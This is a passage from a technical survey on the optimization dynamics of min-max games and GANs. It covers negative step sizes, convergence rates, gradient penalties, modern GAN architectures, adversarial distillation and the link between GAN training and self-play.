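### Negative step sizes

Shugart and Altschuler show that GDA converges on $xy$ without any extra term if some of its step sizes are negative, so that a player sometimes moves in the direction that worsens its own objective. In their schedule for bilinear games, $x$ takes a step of size $h$ while $y$ takes one of size $-h$, and the signs swap on the next step.

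From $(1,0)$ with $h=0.1$, the opponent should raise $y$ but lowers it, which gives $(1,-0.1)$. On the second step, the first player moves the wrong way and the opponent the right way, which gives $(0.99,0)$. In general, the first-order movements cancel over two steps, and what remains is

$$x_{t+2}=(1-h^2)\,x_t,\qquad y_{t+2}=(1-h^2)\,y_t.$$

The test run ends at 0.605. Shugart and Altschuler compare the mechanism to parallel parking, where driving forwards and backwards at slightly different angles moves a car sideways. Two steps of the schedule use only first derivatives but equal one step of gradient descent on $\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2$, the quantity that consensus optimisation reduces. With $h=1$, the players reach the equilibrium of $xy$ in two steps.

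They also prove that GDA cannot converge on $xy$ if its step sizes are constant, never negative, or always the same for both players. Non-negative steps fail because each update multiplies areas by $1+\alpha_t\beta_t$, which is at least 1, so the updates cannot shrink a small region to a point. Constant steps of opposite sign reduce areas but stretch them in one direction, and the iterates diverge in that direction.

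In a bilinear game with many interaction strengths, varying $h$ from pair to pair reduces the number of steps to order $\sqrt\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$, the best possible for any method that uses only gradients. The known bounds for extragradient and optimistic GDA with their usual settings are of order $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$. For $\kappa=10{,}000$, the factor that depends on $\kappa$ falls from 10,000 to 100. The bilinear schedule can fail when gradients are nonlinear, so for general convex-concave problems the players use a modified schedule, in which one of the four step sizes in each pair is zero and a randomly chosen player takes the backward step. The guarantee then covers only the best iterate of the run.

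These schedules work because they treat $x$ and $y$ differently. Most other methods come from the theory of variational inequalities, where the problem is to find a point $z^*$ such that $v(z^*)\cdot(z-z^*)\ge0$ for every permitted $z$. This formulation joins the players' parameters into one vector and ignores which of them belong to the minimiser. *Min-Max Optimization Is Strictly Easier Than Variational Inequalities* (Shugart and Altschuler, 2025) proves that methods can converge faster if they use this information. The proof covers only unconstrained quadratics, and the gap is modest. For convex-concave problems, the best method that treats the players alike needs about 2.6 times as many steps as one that does not, or about 1.3 times as many if the problem is strongly convex-concave.

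### Guarantees for convex-concave problems

On $xy$, most of these methods shrink the distance at a steady rate. Convex-concave problems in general can be much flatter near a solution, so the guarantees for them are slower. The known rates for smooth, unconstrained problems with exact gradients are:

| Method | Convex-concave: squared gradient length after $T$ steps | Strongly convex-concave: steps to reach error $\varepsilon$ |
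|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | may not converge | $\kappa^2\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Alternating GDA | may not converge | $\kappa^{1.5}\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Extragradient, optimistic GDA | $1/T$, last iterate | $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum | $1/T$, averaged over the run | $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
| GDA with negative step sizes | $1/T$, best iterate | $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ |
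| Anchored GDA | $1/T$, last iterate | – |

All entries omit constant factors. In the last column, $\kappa$ is $L/\mu$, where $\mu$ measures the strength of the curvature. No gradient-based method can improve on $\kappa\log(1/\varepsilon)$ by more than a constant factor. In the middle column, combining extragradient with anchoring gives $1/T^2$, which is also the best possible order.

These global guarantees do not cover a GAN or a classifier under attack, because the losses in both cases are not convex-concave. Convergence from nearby starting points is easier to prove, because a smooth game behaves almost like a quadratic one close to a critical point. *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* also proves last-iterate convergence of an extragradient method for "coherent" problems, which Gidel and colleagues describe as a class only slightly wider than the convex-concave one.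 The limits from the previous section also apply to these methods in non-convex games without such structure.

### Noisy gradients

Training on random batches adds noise to every gradient, and the noise can undo what extragradient gains. Suppose that each gradient in the game $xy$ has independent noise with total variance $\sigma^2$. One extragradient step then changes the mean squared distance $m$ to

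$$m'=(1-\eta^2+\eta^4)\,m+(\eta^2+\eta^4)\,\sigma^2.$$

Both the progress and the added noise are of order $\eta^2$. The distance settles where they balance, at $m=\sigma^2(1+\eta^2)/(1-\eta^2)$, which is close to $\sigma^2$ for every small step size. Reducing the step size, the usual remedy for noise, therefore slows the approach but does not bring the players closer to the equilibrium. In a strongly convex-concave game, the progress is of order $\eta$, so it exceeds the noise when $\eta$ is small.

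Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, restore convergence by creating that curvature artificially. They add $\tfrac\tau2\|x\|^2-\tfrac\tau2\|y\|^2$ to the objective and run ordinary stochastic extragradient or optimistic GDA on the modified objective. A larger $\tau$ makes convergence faster and steadier but distorts the solution more, so $\tau$ must balance the two.

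With noise, if the number of steps $T$ is fixed in advance and the players' choices are bounded, the duality gap at the last iterate shrinks in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$. The best earlier rate under comparable assumptions was about $T^{-1/7}$. Reducing the gap tenfold now takes about 10,000 times as many steps, rather than ten million times as many. When $T$ is not known in advance, $\tau$ and the step size must both shrink during the run, and the rate for constrained problems is $T^{-1/5}$. The average iterate still has a much stronger guarantee of $T^{-1/2}$, so a tenfold reduction takes only 100 times as many steps. All these rates assume a convex-concave loss.

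### Harmonic games

Optimism also has a guarantee in harmonic games, which need not be convex-concave or zero-sum. These games can have any number of players, each with finitely many options. They are defined by the condition that, whatever options the players have chosen, a weighted sum of what they would gain or lose by switching to each alternative is zero. Matching pennies is harmonic, as is every two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses all the options.

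In these games, the continuous-time learners from the earlier section on recurrence, who maximise their accumulated payoff minus a penalty, keep returning close to where they started. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies the same rule in discrete steps. In harmonic games whose payoffs are sums of two-player interactions, the players move away from equilibrium at a geometric rate. If each player also adds a forecast of the next payoff to the accumulated payoff, as in optimistic GDA, the last iterate converges linearly to a Nash equilibrium. The same holds for an extragradient version.

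The theorem holds for a small enough step size under a mild regularity condition, even if the equilibrium is not unique. Its proof shows that optimistic steps reduce an energy that the continuous motion conserves, much as they shrink the circles in $xy$. The theorem covers players who adjust the probabilities of listed options, so it does not extend to players who adjust neural network weights.

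## Do real GANs behave as the theory says?

Real GANs partly behave as the theory says. Trained GANs rotate around the points they reach, as predicted, and a penalty that stops the rotation in a two-parameter example also helps large networks. But training often produces good generators at points that are not Nash equilibria, and large models become unstable for reasons that are absent from the small examples.

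### The generator's usual loss

In their 2014 paper, Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed a replacement for the generator's min-max loss. This non-saturating loss became the usual choice:

$$\text{min-max: }\ \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1-D(G(z)))]\qquad\qquad \text{non-saturating: }\ -\mathbb{E}_z[\log D(G(z))]$$

Both losses fall as the discriminator rates generated images more highly, but their gradients differ in size. The discriminator computes a score $s$, which can be any real number, and converts it to a probability with $D=\sigma(s)=1/(1+e^{-s})$. The derivative with respect to $s$ is $-D$ for the min-max loss and $-(1-D)$ for the non-saturating loss. If the discriminator gives a generated image a 1% chance of being real, these derivatives are −0.01 and −0.99. The min-max loss therefore gives the generator almost no gradient early in training, when the discriminator easily rejects generated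 images.

The two losses also weight images differently. If one generated image has $D=0.01$ and another has $D=0.5$, the min-max loss puts 50 times as much weight on the more convincing image, whereas the non-saturating loss puts about twice as much on the less convincing one.

Only the generator's loss changes, so the game is no longer zero-sum and guarantees for zero-sum games do not strictly apply. For a generated image with $D=p$, the two players' losses sum to $-\log p-\log(1-p)$, which is 1.39 at $p=0.5$ and 4.62 at $p=0.01$. At the ideal solution, where $D$ is 1/2 for every image, the original and modified generator losses have the same gradient.

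### The Dirac-GAN

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduce a GAN to two numbers. All the real data are at 0, the generator puts all its samples at one point $\theta$, and the discriminator's score is $s(u)=\psi u$. They call this the Dirac-GAN, after the distribution that puts all its probability on a single point. With positive scores meaning "real", the min-max objective is

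$$V(\theta,\psi)=-\log2-\log(1+e^{\psi\theta}),$$

and continuous gradient descent-ascent (GDA) gives

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=-\sigma(\psi\theta)\,\theta.$$

The quantity $\theta^2+\psi^2$ is constant, so the players circle the equilibrium at $(0,0)$, as in the game $xy$. If the generator starts at $\theta=1$, the discriminator learns a negative slope, which rates points further left as more real, so the generator moves left. The slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. Discrete steps also behave as they do in $xy$, and separate learning rates did not help.

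An earlier theorem shows that GANs converge locally if the real and generated distributions both have a density over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues argue that images don't meet this condition, because they probably lie on a thin surface within the space of all pixel values. Nothing in training then flattens the discriminator in the directions that lead off the surface, so it can push even a perfect generator away from the real distribution.

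The non-saturating loss changes the Dirac-GAN only slightly. The generator's speed becomes $\sigma(-\psi\theta)\psi$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\tfrac12(\theta^2+\psi^2)=-\theta\psi\tanh\!\big(\tfrac12\theta\psi\big)\le0.$$

The players now spiral inwards, but near the equilibrium the pull shrinks with the fourth power of the distance. Halving the distance from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 190 turns around it. Mescheder and colleagues also describe this convergence as extremely slow. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the outward error balances the pull at a distance of roughly 0.45, so the players never reach the equilibrium.

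### The R1 penalty

Mescheder and colleagues make training converge by penalising the discriminator for having a slope at the real data:

$$R_1=\frac\gamma2\,\mathbb{E}_{u\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\|\nabla_u s(u)\|^2\big]$$

In the Dirac-GAN this equals $\tfrac\gamma2\psi^2$, which gives the discriminator the curvature it lacked. Near the equilibrium, the eigenvalues of the motion are

$$-\frac\gamma2\pm\sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4}-\frac14}.$$

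With $\gamma=0.2$, the players still rotate, but each rotation brings them about 72% closer to the equilibrium. At $\gamma=1$ the rotation disappears. A much larger penalty slows training because the discriminator becomes too flat to guide the generator. At $\gamma=5$, for example, one eigenvalue is only about −0.05.

The penalty in a Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) instead pushes the length of the discriminator's slope towards 1. The discriminator therefore keeps moving the generator after the generator has reached the data, and training the Dirac-GAN with this penalty does not converge.

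For general networks, Mescheder and colleagues prove that GDA with R1 converges if it starts near an equilibrium, the steps are small, the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator can detect any deviation from it. The same holds for R2, which applies the penalty to generated samples. In their image experiments, including one on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the generated images quickly lost variety without a penalty, whereas training with R1 was stable.

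### Training need not descend a divergence

If the discriminator were always at its best response, the generator would descend the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its distribution and the data. The Dirac-GAN shows that this picture can be misleading. The divergence between two separate points is $\log2$ however far apart they are, so it has no slope to descend. There is also no best discriminator, because a steeper one always separates the points better. Yet training with R1 converges. At $\gamma=0.2$ the generator crosses 0 repeatedly as it spirals in, and at each crossing the divergence drops to zero and then jumps back to $\log2$.

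In *Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017), William Fedus and colleagues found that GANs could learn distributions in situations where gradient descent on a divergence should have failed, and that gradient penalties helped even where the divergence view did not predict that they would.

Adding noise to real and generated images makes their distributions overlap, which gives the divergence a slope again. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes DiffusionGAN, which adds noise to both in the same way before the discriminator compares them. Noise also stabilises the dynamics. In the Dirac-GAN, Mescheder and colleagues' formula implies that Gaussian noise with variance 2 removes the rotation near the equilibrium.

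### Rotation in trained networks

Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, tested whether the parameters of neural networks also rotate during training. They trained GANs with the non-saturating loss and with WGAN-GP on 10,000 numbers from a mixture of two normal distributions, the MNIST digits, and the CIFAR10 photographs. The networks ranged from a single hidden layer to a ResNet. On the mixture, plain gradient descent was unstable and its gradients stayed large, so they used extragradient. For the main image results, they used an extragradient version of the Adam optimiser.

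Their measure, the path-angle, follows a straight line from the initial parameters to the trained ones and slightly beyond. At each point measured, it is the cosine of the angle between the line and the players' combined gradient. If the players are only attracted to the solution, the gradient runs along the line and the cosine switches sign near the trained parameters. If they only rotate around the solution, the gradient is perpendicular to the line nearly everywhere. But the trained parameters are never exactly at the solution, so the line passes slightly to one side of it. There the gradient briefly runs along the line, which produces a bump in the cosine.

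Every GAN they tested had the bump. On MNIST and CIFAR10, the bump came with a change of sign, which indicates both rotation and attraction. Many eigenvalues of the game's derivative matrix had large imaginary parts, which also indicates rotation. With the non-saturating loss, the eigenvalues clustered near the imaginary axis, where rotation dominates, whereas WGAN-GP had more attraction.

Berard and colleagues then examined the curvature of each player's loss. At a local Nash equilibrium, the generator's loss cannot curve downwards in any direction while the discriminator is held fixed. In all the trained GANs, it curved downwards in at least one direction, so the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss. With the non-saturating loss on CIFAR10, the discriminator was also at a saddle point of its loss. The generators still produced good samples.

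Such a point can be stable because the opponent also changes. In one of the paper's examples, the generator controls $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and its loss at the stable point has the shape $\theta_2^2-\tfrac12\theta_1^2$. Changing $\theta_1$ would lower the generator's loss if the discriminator stayed fixed, but the discriminator's response rotates the loss surface until moving in the same direction raises the loss. The paper compares this to a ball on a saddle, which rolls off if the saddle is still but stays near the centre if the saddle rotates fast enough.

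A single direction of clearly negative curvature rules out a local Nash equilibrium, so that part of the finding is strong. The evidence for stability is weaker. Berard and colleagues computed only the largest eigenvalues, and a smaller one could correspond to an unstable direction. At some end points even the computed eigenvalues showed instability, yet those models performed about as well as the others.

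### Does simultaneous training regularise GANs?

If good generators are stable only because the discriminator keeps reacting, GANs may work because of the interaction between the two networks. Florian Schäfer, Hongkai Zheng and Anima Anandkumar argued this in 2019, calling the effect implicit competitive regularisation. An unrestricted discriminator with enough training could reject every generated image because of flaws that no person would notice. Training both networks together favours discriminators that the generator cannot quickly defeat. To support this, Schäfer and colleagues removed the penalty from an existing WGAN-GP program and trained with competitive gradient descent, in which each player anticipates the other's step, and the inception score on CIFAR10 improved.

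This effect alone is not enough with ordinary updates, since Mescheder and colleagues' image models trained without a penalty lost variety. Discriminators in successful GANs can also be far from their best responses. In *UCD*, Xia, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested a state-of-the-art GAN's discriminator, which scores an image together with a class label. They paired real images with each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels in turn, and the correct label was among the three highest-scoring only about 10% of the time.

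To address this, Xia and colleagues withhold the label, so that the discriminator has to recognise the class, and add a classification loss and a loss that rewards consistent features. The correct label was then in the top three about 40% of the time. They interpret this as progress towards a Nash equilibrium, but the new discriminator is trained on classification, so it should do better on this test whether or not it is closer to equilibrium. Also, at an exact equilibrium, an image has zero density under a wrong label in both distributions, so the formula for the best discriminator becomes 0/0. The improvement in image quality, discussed below, is better evidence for the method.

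### Mode collapse

A GAN suffers mode collapse when its generator covers only part of the variety in the data. The order of play helps to explain this. Suppose half the real images are of type A and half of type B, and the current discriminator gives A images a 0.6 probability of being real and B images 0.4. The generator's best response is to produce only A. The discriminator's best response is then $D=1/3$ for A and $D=1$ for B, so the generator switches entirely to B, and the cycle continues. In 2016, Luke Metz and colleagues trained a GAN on eight Gaussian clusters arranged in a ring and saw the generator move from cluster to cluster in this way. If the generator had to choose before the discriminator, as the min-max problem requires, its best choice would be an equal mixture of A and B.

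Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline*, attribute mode collapse to the loss as well. When one boundary separates all the real images from all the generated ones, the generator can lower its loss by moving every sample just across it, wherever the samples land. They use a loss from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018) that scores each generated image relative to a real one:

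$$\min_G\max_s\ \mathbb{E}_{u,z}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(u)-s(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Earlier work had shown that this loss has no local minima that correspond to missing modes, but gradient steps may still fail to find the solution. In the Dirac-GAN the real data always score 0, so the relativistic objective is the same as the original one up to a constant, and the players circle as before. Huang and colleagues therefore add gradient penalties, and they prove local convergence with either R1 or R2.

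In practice they needed both. They tested four combinations on StackedMNIST, whose images each combine three digits and so have 1,000 equally common modes. The KL divergence here measures how unevenly the generator covers them:

| Loss | Penalties | Modes found | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relativistic | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Original | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic | R1 only | training diverged | – |
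| Original | R1 only | training diverged | – |

R1 failed despite its convergence theorem because the theorem applies only when training starts near the equilibrium. Early in training, generated images are far from real ones, and a powerful discriminator can be flat at the real images and extremely steep at the generated ones. The discriminator's gradients on generated images exploded whenever training diverged. With gradient penalties on both real and generated images, training was stable, and the relativistic loss then recovered the missing modes.

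### R3GAN and its successors

Huang and colleagues used this loss to build R3GAN, a simplified and modernised version of the image generator StyleGAN2. The usual measure of image quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features a pretrained classifier finds in real and generated images. A lower FID is better.

| Dataset | R3GAN | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces, 256 pixels | 2.75 | StyleGAN2: 3.78 |
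| FFHQ faces, 64 pixels | 1.95 | EDM, a diffusion model that runs its network 79 times per image: 2.39 |
| CIFAR10 | 1.96 | StyleGAN2 with augmented data: 2.42 |
| ImageNet, 64 pixels | 2.09 | EDM, also with 79 network runs per image: 2.23 |

Most of the improvement came from the architecture. In shorter runs on the larger face images, StyleGAN2 without its special features had an FID of 12.46. The new loss lowered this to 11.65, and the modern networks lowered it further to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the stable loss made it possible to change the networks. R3GAN still covers slightly less of the data's variety than many diffusion models, with a recall of 0.59 on 64-pixel ImageNet against their 0.63 or so.

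Other models have since beaten R3GAN. Xia and colleagues' change to the discriminator lowered its FID on 64-pixel ImageNet from 2.09 to 1.80, and their own tuned version reached 1.47. At 256 pixels, Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, reached an FID of 2.18 in a single step with a relativistic loss and approximate versions of both penalties. They also trained their discriminator to match the features of a pretrained vision model.

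Training became unstable again when Hyun and colleagues enlarged their GANs without changing the learning rate. It often diverged, because at the same learning rate each step changes a wider network's outputs more. They fixed this by making the learning rate inversely proportional to the network's width.

*Adversarial Flow Models* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found another cause of instability, one that cannot occur in the Dirac-GAN. Many generators produce the same distribution by assigning noise to images in different ways, and the adversarial loss does not favour any of them, so the generator keeps drifting between them. With a standard transformer, training diverged at every penalty strength tested, with FIDs above 170 after 20 epochs. Adding the squared distance between each noise input and its output to the generator's loss favours a single assignment, and reduced the FID to about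 54.

This extra term competes with the adversarial loss, because on its own it would make the generator return the noise unchanged. In multi-objective terms, Lin and colleagues scalarise the two losses with a weight that changes during training. After 100 epochs, a constant weight of 0.2 gave an FID of 29.4, and lowering the weight gradually to 0.01 gave 8.51. Their largest standard model reached 2.38, and a version with 112 layers reached 1.94.

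GANs no longer hold the one-step record on this benchmark. *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reports an FID of 1.29 with a non-GAN method.

### Adversarial losses in diffusion models

Researchers now often use adversarial losses to speed up or improve other generative models. A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and distillation trains a student model to do the same in one or a few. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) describes GAN losses as widely used for this purpose. The discriminator is commonly a frozen copy of the diffusion model with small trainable parts on top, as in *NitroFusion2* (2026). Many methods add a second loss that keeps the student close to its teacher.

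The adversarial stage can also come last. *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) first distils a model, then alternates discriminator and generator steps, with the discriminator's learning rate four times the generator's. In *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), Lin, Yang and colleagues used adversarial training on an existing multi-step model and cut its FID from 8.26 to 3.63. Both scores were measured without guidance, a common technique for steering samples towards the requested class.

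Li, You and Huang (2026), in *ROAD*, distilled the text-to-image model SDXL to one step using only a non-saturating adversarial loss and a gradient penalty. The one-step model had an FID of 11.03 on a standard set of captions, better than its multi-step teacher's. The discriminator passes images through a frozen encoder and randomly mixes the resulting features. With one fixed random mixing, quality improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly deteriorated.

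Meanwhile, the discriminator still appeared to separate real from generated images clearly, with their scores about 5.0 apart on average. When Li and colleagues replaced the mixing with a new random one, the gap fell to about zero. The discriminator had adapted to one particular mixing of the features, and the generator had trained only against that mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the late deterioration.

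BigGAN, a large ImageNet model from 2018, had also collapsed late in training, and its developers used versions saved before the collapse. The causes may differ from those in Li and colleagues' runs, but in both cases the discriminator's scores did not show that a failure was coming.

Instability is still a common complaint. *VA-TDM* (2026) lists it, along with limited scalability, as a key remaining challenge for GANs. *Efficient Diffusion Distillation via Embedding Loss* (2026) objects that the generator's loss changes whenever the discriminator does, that training needs 1.5 to 2 times as much computation, and that gradients explode as the discriminator approaches its optimum and $D$ approaches zero on generated images. The last objection needs correcting, because although the derivative of $-\log D$ with respect to $D$ does grow without limit, the derivative with respect to the score $s$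 is $-(1-D)$, which never exceeds 1 in size. Gradients explode when the discriminator's score changes too steeply with the image, and R1 and R2 penalise that steepness.

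## Is GAN training a form of self-play?

GAN training with simultaneous gradient steps is exactly self-play in a slightly larger game, in which each agent has both a generator and a discriminator. This larger game helps explain why self-play succeeded in chess and Go while GANs became known for instability. Self-play makes steady progress when a single rating for each agent determines most results, but near a GAN's solution such a rating determines very few of them.

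### The disagreement

Balduzzi and colleagues exclude GANs from their 2019 theory of self-play because a generator's weights would be meaningless in a discriminator, and vice versa. Neither network can therefore play against a copy of itself, and the symmetry condition $\phi(v,w)=-\phi(w,v)$ can't be stated. The theory also excludes much of coevolution, which often pits different kinds of populations against each other, such as predators and prey. Coevolution includes both a chess program that plays itself and a GAN.

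A year later, Balduzzi, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth markets*, placed GANs, adversarial training and self-play in one class. In a smooth market, player $i$ controls the parameters $w_i$ and earns the profit

$$\pi_i=h_i(w_i)+\sum_{j\ne i}g_{ij}(w_i,w_j),\qquad g_{ij}(w_i,w_j)+g_{ji}(w_j,w_i)=0.$$

The term $h_i$ depends only on the player's own parameters, and whatever one player gains from an interaction, the other loses. A GAN is a market with two players, at least when its losses are zero-sum or nearly so. In adversarial training, the interactions form a star, with the classifier at the centre and one opponent for each training example. In self-play within a population, every agent interacts with every other, and $g_{ij}$ is the probability that agent $i$ beats agent $j$, minus one half.

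Membership in a common class doesn't make GAN training a kind of self-play. That requires a way round the missing symmetry.

### One agent with both roles

Chess is not symmetric either, because White moves first. The usual remedy is to have two agents play twice, once with each colour, and add up the results. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) treats all turn-based games this way.

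Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2011), in *Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, call this construction the von Neumann symmetrisation and trace it to a 1950 paper by George Brown and John von Neumann. David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published another construction in the same year. Their construction usually gives smaller payoff tables, but its equilibria are always mixed. Under it, even a game in which each player has only one option and the first player always wins a point becomes rock-paper-scissors.

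To apply the von Neumann version to a min-max problem, let one agent $v=(x,y)$ hold both roles. Its score against another agent $v'=(x',y')$ is

$$\phi(v,v')=f(x',y)-f(x,y').$$

The first term is what $v$ gains as the maximising player, and the second is what it loses as the minimising player. In a GAN, each agent's discriminator classifies the other agent's images. Swapping the two agents reverses the sign, so the game is symmetric and zero-sum.

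Duersch and colleagues do not discuss learning, but the link to gradient descent-ascent (GDA) is a short derivation from their construction. Self-play freezes a copy $v'$ of the current agent and moves $v$ in the direction that raises $\phi$. Since $x$ appears only in the second term and $y$ only in the first,

$$\nabla_x\phi=-\nabla_xf(x,y'),\qquad \nabla_y\phi=\nabla_yf(x',y).$$

The frozen agent is a copy, so $x'=x$ and $y'=y$, and the step direction is $(-\nabla_xf,\ +\nabla_yf)$. One step of self-play is therefore one step of simultaneous GDA, as long as the algorithm makes a new copy after each step. The derivation requires $f$ to be differentiable but does not use convexity.

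The aims of the two methods also match. Self-play tries to minimise the worst opponent's winning margin, which here is

$$\max_{v'}\phi(v',v)=\max_{y'}f(x,y')-\min_{x'}f(x',y).$$

This is the duality gap, the measure used earlier for averaged iterates. Its first term depends only on $x$ and its second only on $y$, so the best agent's $x$ solves the min-max problem and its $y$ solves the max-min problem, even if the game has no equilibrium. For $f=(x-y)^2$ on the unit interval, the best agents have $x=1/2$, and their strongest opponent beats them by 1/4.

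Matching pennies is a small example. HT denotes an agent that shows heads as the first player and tails as the second. When two agents play two rounds, swapping roles in between, TT beats HT, TH beats TT, HH beats TH, and HT beats HH, each by two points, and the other pairs tie. An agent that always learns the best response to a frozen copy of itself therefore cycles through all four strategies.

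Duersch and colleagues call a symmetric zero-sum game a generalised rock-paper-scissors game if every option loses to some other option. They prove that these are exactly the symmetric zero-sum games without a pure equilibrium. So when a GAN has no Nash equilibrium, as in Farnia and Ozdaglar's example, every pair of generator and discriminator loses to some other pair.

Under a looser notion of symmetry, the players can trade places if their options are also relabelled. Shapley points out in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* that matching pennies already has this symmetry. For a GAN to have it, a relabelling would have to match every generator with a discriminator of exactly opposite effect, and there is no reason to expect one between networks with different inputs and outputs.

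The objection about exchanging weights does not rule out the equivalence, but it identifies a practical difference. In chess, one network usually plays both colours, so what it learns as White also helps it as Black. In a GAN, $x$ and $y$ are separate halves of the agent, so improving one does not directly improve the other.

### Alternating steps, long rounds and unequal losses

The identity is exact only for simultaneous steps. When the players alternate, the generator takes a step, the algorithm refreshes the copy, and then the discriminator takes a step. This is still a kind of self-play, but no single gradient step of the whole agent reproduces it. The difference matters because on $f=xy$ simultaneous steps spiral outwards, while alternating steps stay bounded.

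Self-play systems often train against the same frozen opponent for many steps. In the game $xy$, the gradient against a frozen opponent is constant, so ten steps of size 0.1 against one copy equal a single GDA step of size 1, which doubles the squared distance from the equilibrium. Ten steps of size 0.1 with a fresh copy each time increase that distance by only about 10%. In a purely cyclic game, training longer against each opponent therefore makes the divergence worse.

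The non-saturating loss breaks a different part of the link. If the generator's loss is $L_G$ and the discriminator's is $L_D$, the agent's score becomes

$$u(v,v')=-L_G(x,y')-L_D(x',y).$$

Its gradient against a frozen copy still gives each network the usual simultaneous update. But the two agents' scores no longer sum to zero, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean beating the opponent. The correspondence between equilibria still partly holds. *On Symmetric Bimatrix Games* (Griesmer, Hoffman and Robinson) shows that every two-player game, zero-sum or not, has equivalent symmetric games whose symmetric equilibria yield equilibria of the original.

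Scoring each agent on its margin, $u(v,v')-u(v',v)$, would restore the zero-sum property. Duersch and colleagues study this method for symmetric games in general. In a GAN, it would change the generator's loss on an image to $-\log D+\log(1-D)=-s$, where $s$ is the discriminator's raw score. The generator would then maximise that score directly, as in a Wasserstein GAN.

### Transitive and cyclic games

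Because simultaneous GDA is self-play, the theory of when self-play makes progress applies to it. Balduzzi and colleagues call a game transitive if each agent has a rating $r$ and the result is the difference in ratings:

$$\phi(v,w)=r(v)-r(w).$$

Every opponent then gives the same gradient, $\nabla r(v)$, and self-play is ordinary gradient ascent on the rating. Training against one fixed opponent would work equally well.

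In practice, win probabilities level off as the gap in skill grows. The Elo system, used for chess ratings, passes the difference in ratings through a sigmoid. The best direction is still the same against every opponent, but the gradient shrinks as the match becomes one-sided. The gradient against an opponent that the agent beats 99% of the time is about 4% as large as against an equal. Self-play avoids this problem because the agent always plays an equally skilled copy of itself.

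A game is cyclic if every agent's average score against the population is zero, so that wins against some agents come with losses against others. Any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive game and a cyclic game. An agent's rating is its average score,

$$r(v)=\int_W\phi(v,w)\,dw,$$

and whatever the difference in ratings fails to explain is the cyclic part. This part averages to zero for every agent, because the ratings themselves average to zero. The two kinds of game are orthogonal under the inner product $\int\phi\,\psi$, taken over pairs of agents. (The formula printed in the paper's appendix multiplies the overall averages of the two games instead, and so always gives zero.)

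Suppose agent A beats B by 5 points and C by 1, and B beats C by 2. If each agent's rating is its average margin against the three agents, weighted equally and counting its tie with itself, then A's rating is 2 and B and C are both rated −1.

| Pair | Result | Difference in ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | +5 | +3 | +2 |
| B against C | +2 | 0 | +2 |
| A against C | +1 | +3 | −2 |

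The cyclic part is a rock-paper-scissors game, even though A beats everyone and the actual results contain no cycle. The split also depends on the population. Adding many more copies of C would change the ratings and therefore the split.

In a cyclic game, an agent can beat its predecessor at every step and never get better overall. Self-play relies on improvements against the latest copy adding up to improvement against all opponents, which only a transitive game guarantees.

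### The disc game is the game xy

The standard example of a cyclic game is the disc game. Agents are points in a disc around the origin, and

$$\phi(v,w)=v_1w_2-v_2w_1.$$

An agent beats every other agent less than 180 degrees anticlockwise from it and loses to every other agent less than 180 degrees clockwise. Three agents at equal distances from the centre and 120 degrees apart therefore form a rock-paper-scissors cycle.

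Symmetrising $f=xy$ gives $\phi(v,v')=x'y-xy'$, which is the disc game with the coordinates ordered as $v=(y,x)$. Research on GANs and research on self-play have thus used the same game as their simplest counterexample, the first to show an optimiser that circles a saddle point and the second to show an agent that cycles through strategies without improving overall.

In the self-play view of the outward spiral, each simultaneous step of size $\eta$ produces an agent that beats its predecessor by $\eta\|v\|^2$, so 100 steps with $\eta=0.1$ from $(1,0)$ give 100 wins in a row. Despite these wins, the agent becomes easier to exploit. Its distance from the centre rises from 1 to 1.64, which raises its largest possible loss to an opponent within distance 2 of the centre from 2 to about 3.3.

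### Where a GAN's rating comes from

Suppose that the players do not interact, so $f(x,y)=a(x)+b(y)$. Then

$$\phi(v,v')=\big[b(y)-a(x)\big]-\big[b(y')-a(x')\big],$$

which is a transitive game with rating $b(y)-a(x)$. The converse also holds, because holding $v'$ fixed in a transitive game forces $f$ to separate in this way. Duersch and colleagues prove a related result. A symmetric zero-sum game has additively separable payoffs exactly when it is a potential game, in which the players in effect climb one shared function.

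For a general $f$, the decomposition separates each player's own contribution from the interaction. If the population pairs values of $x$ and $y$ independently, write

$$f(x,y)=m+a(x)+b(y)+i(x,y),$$

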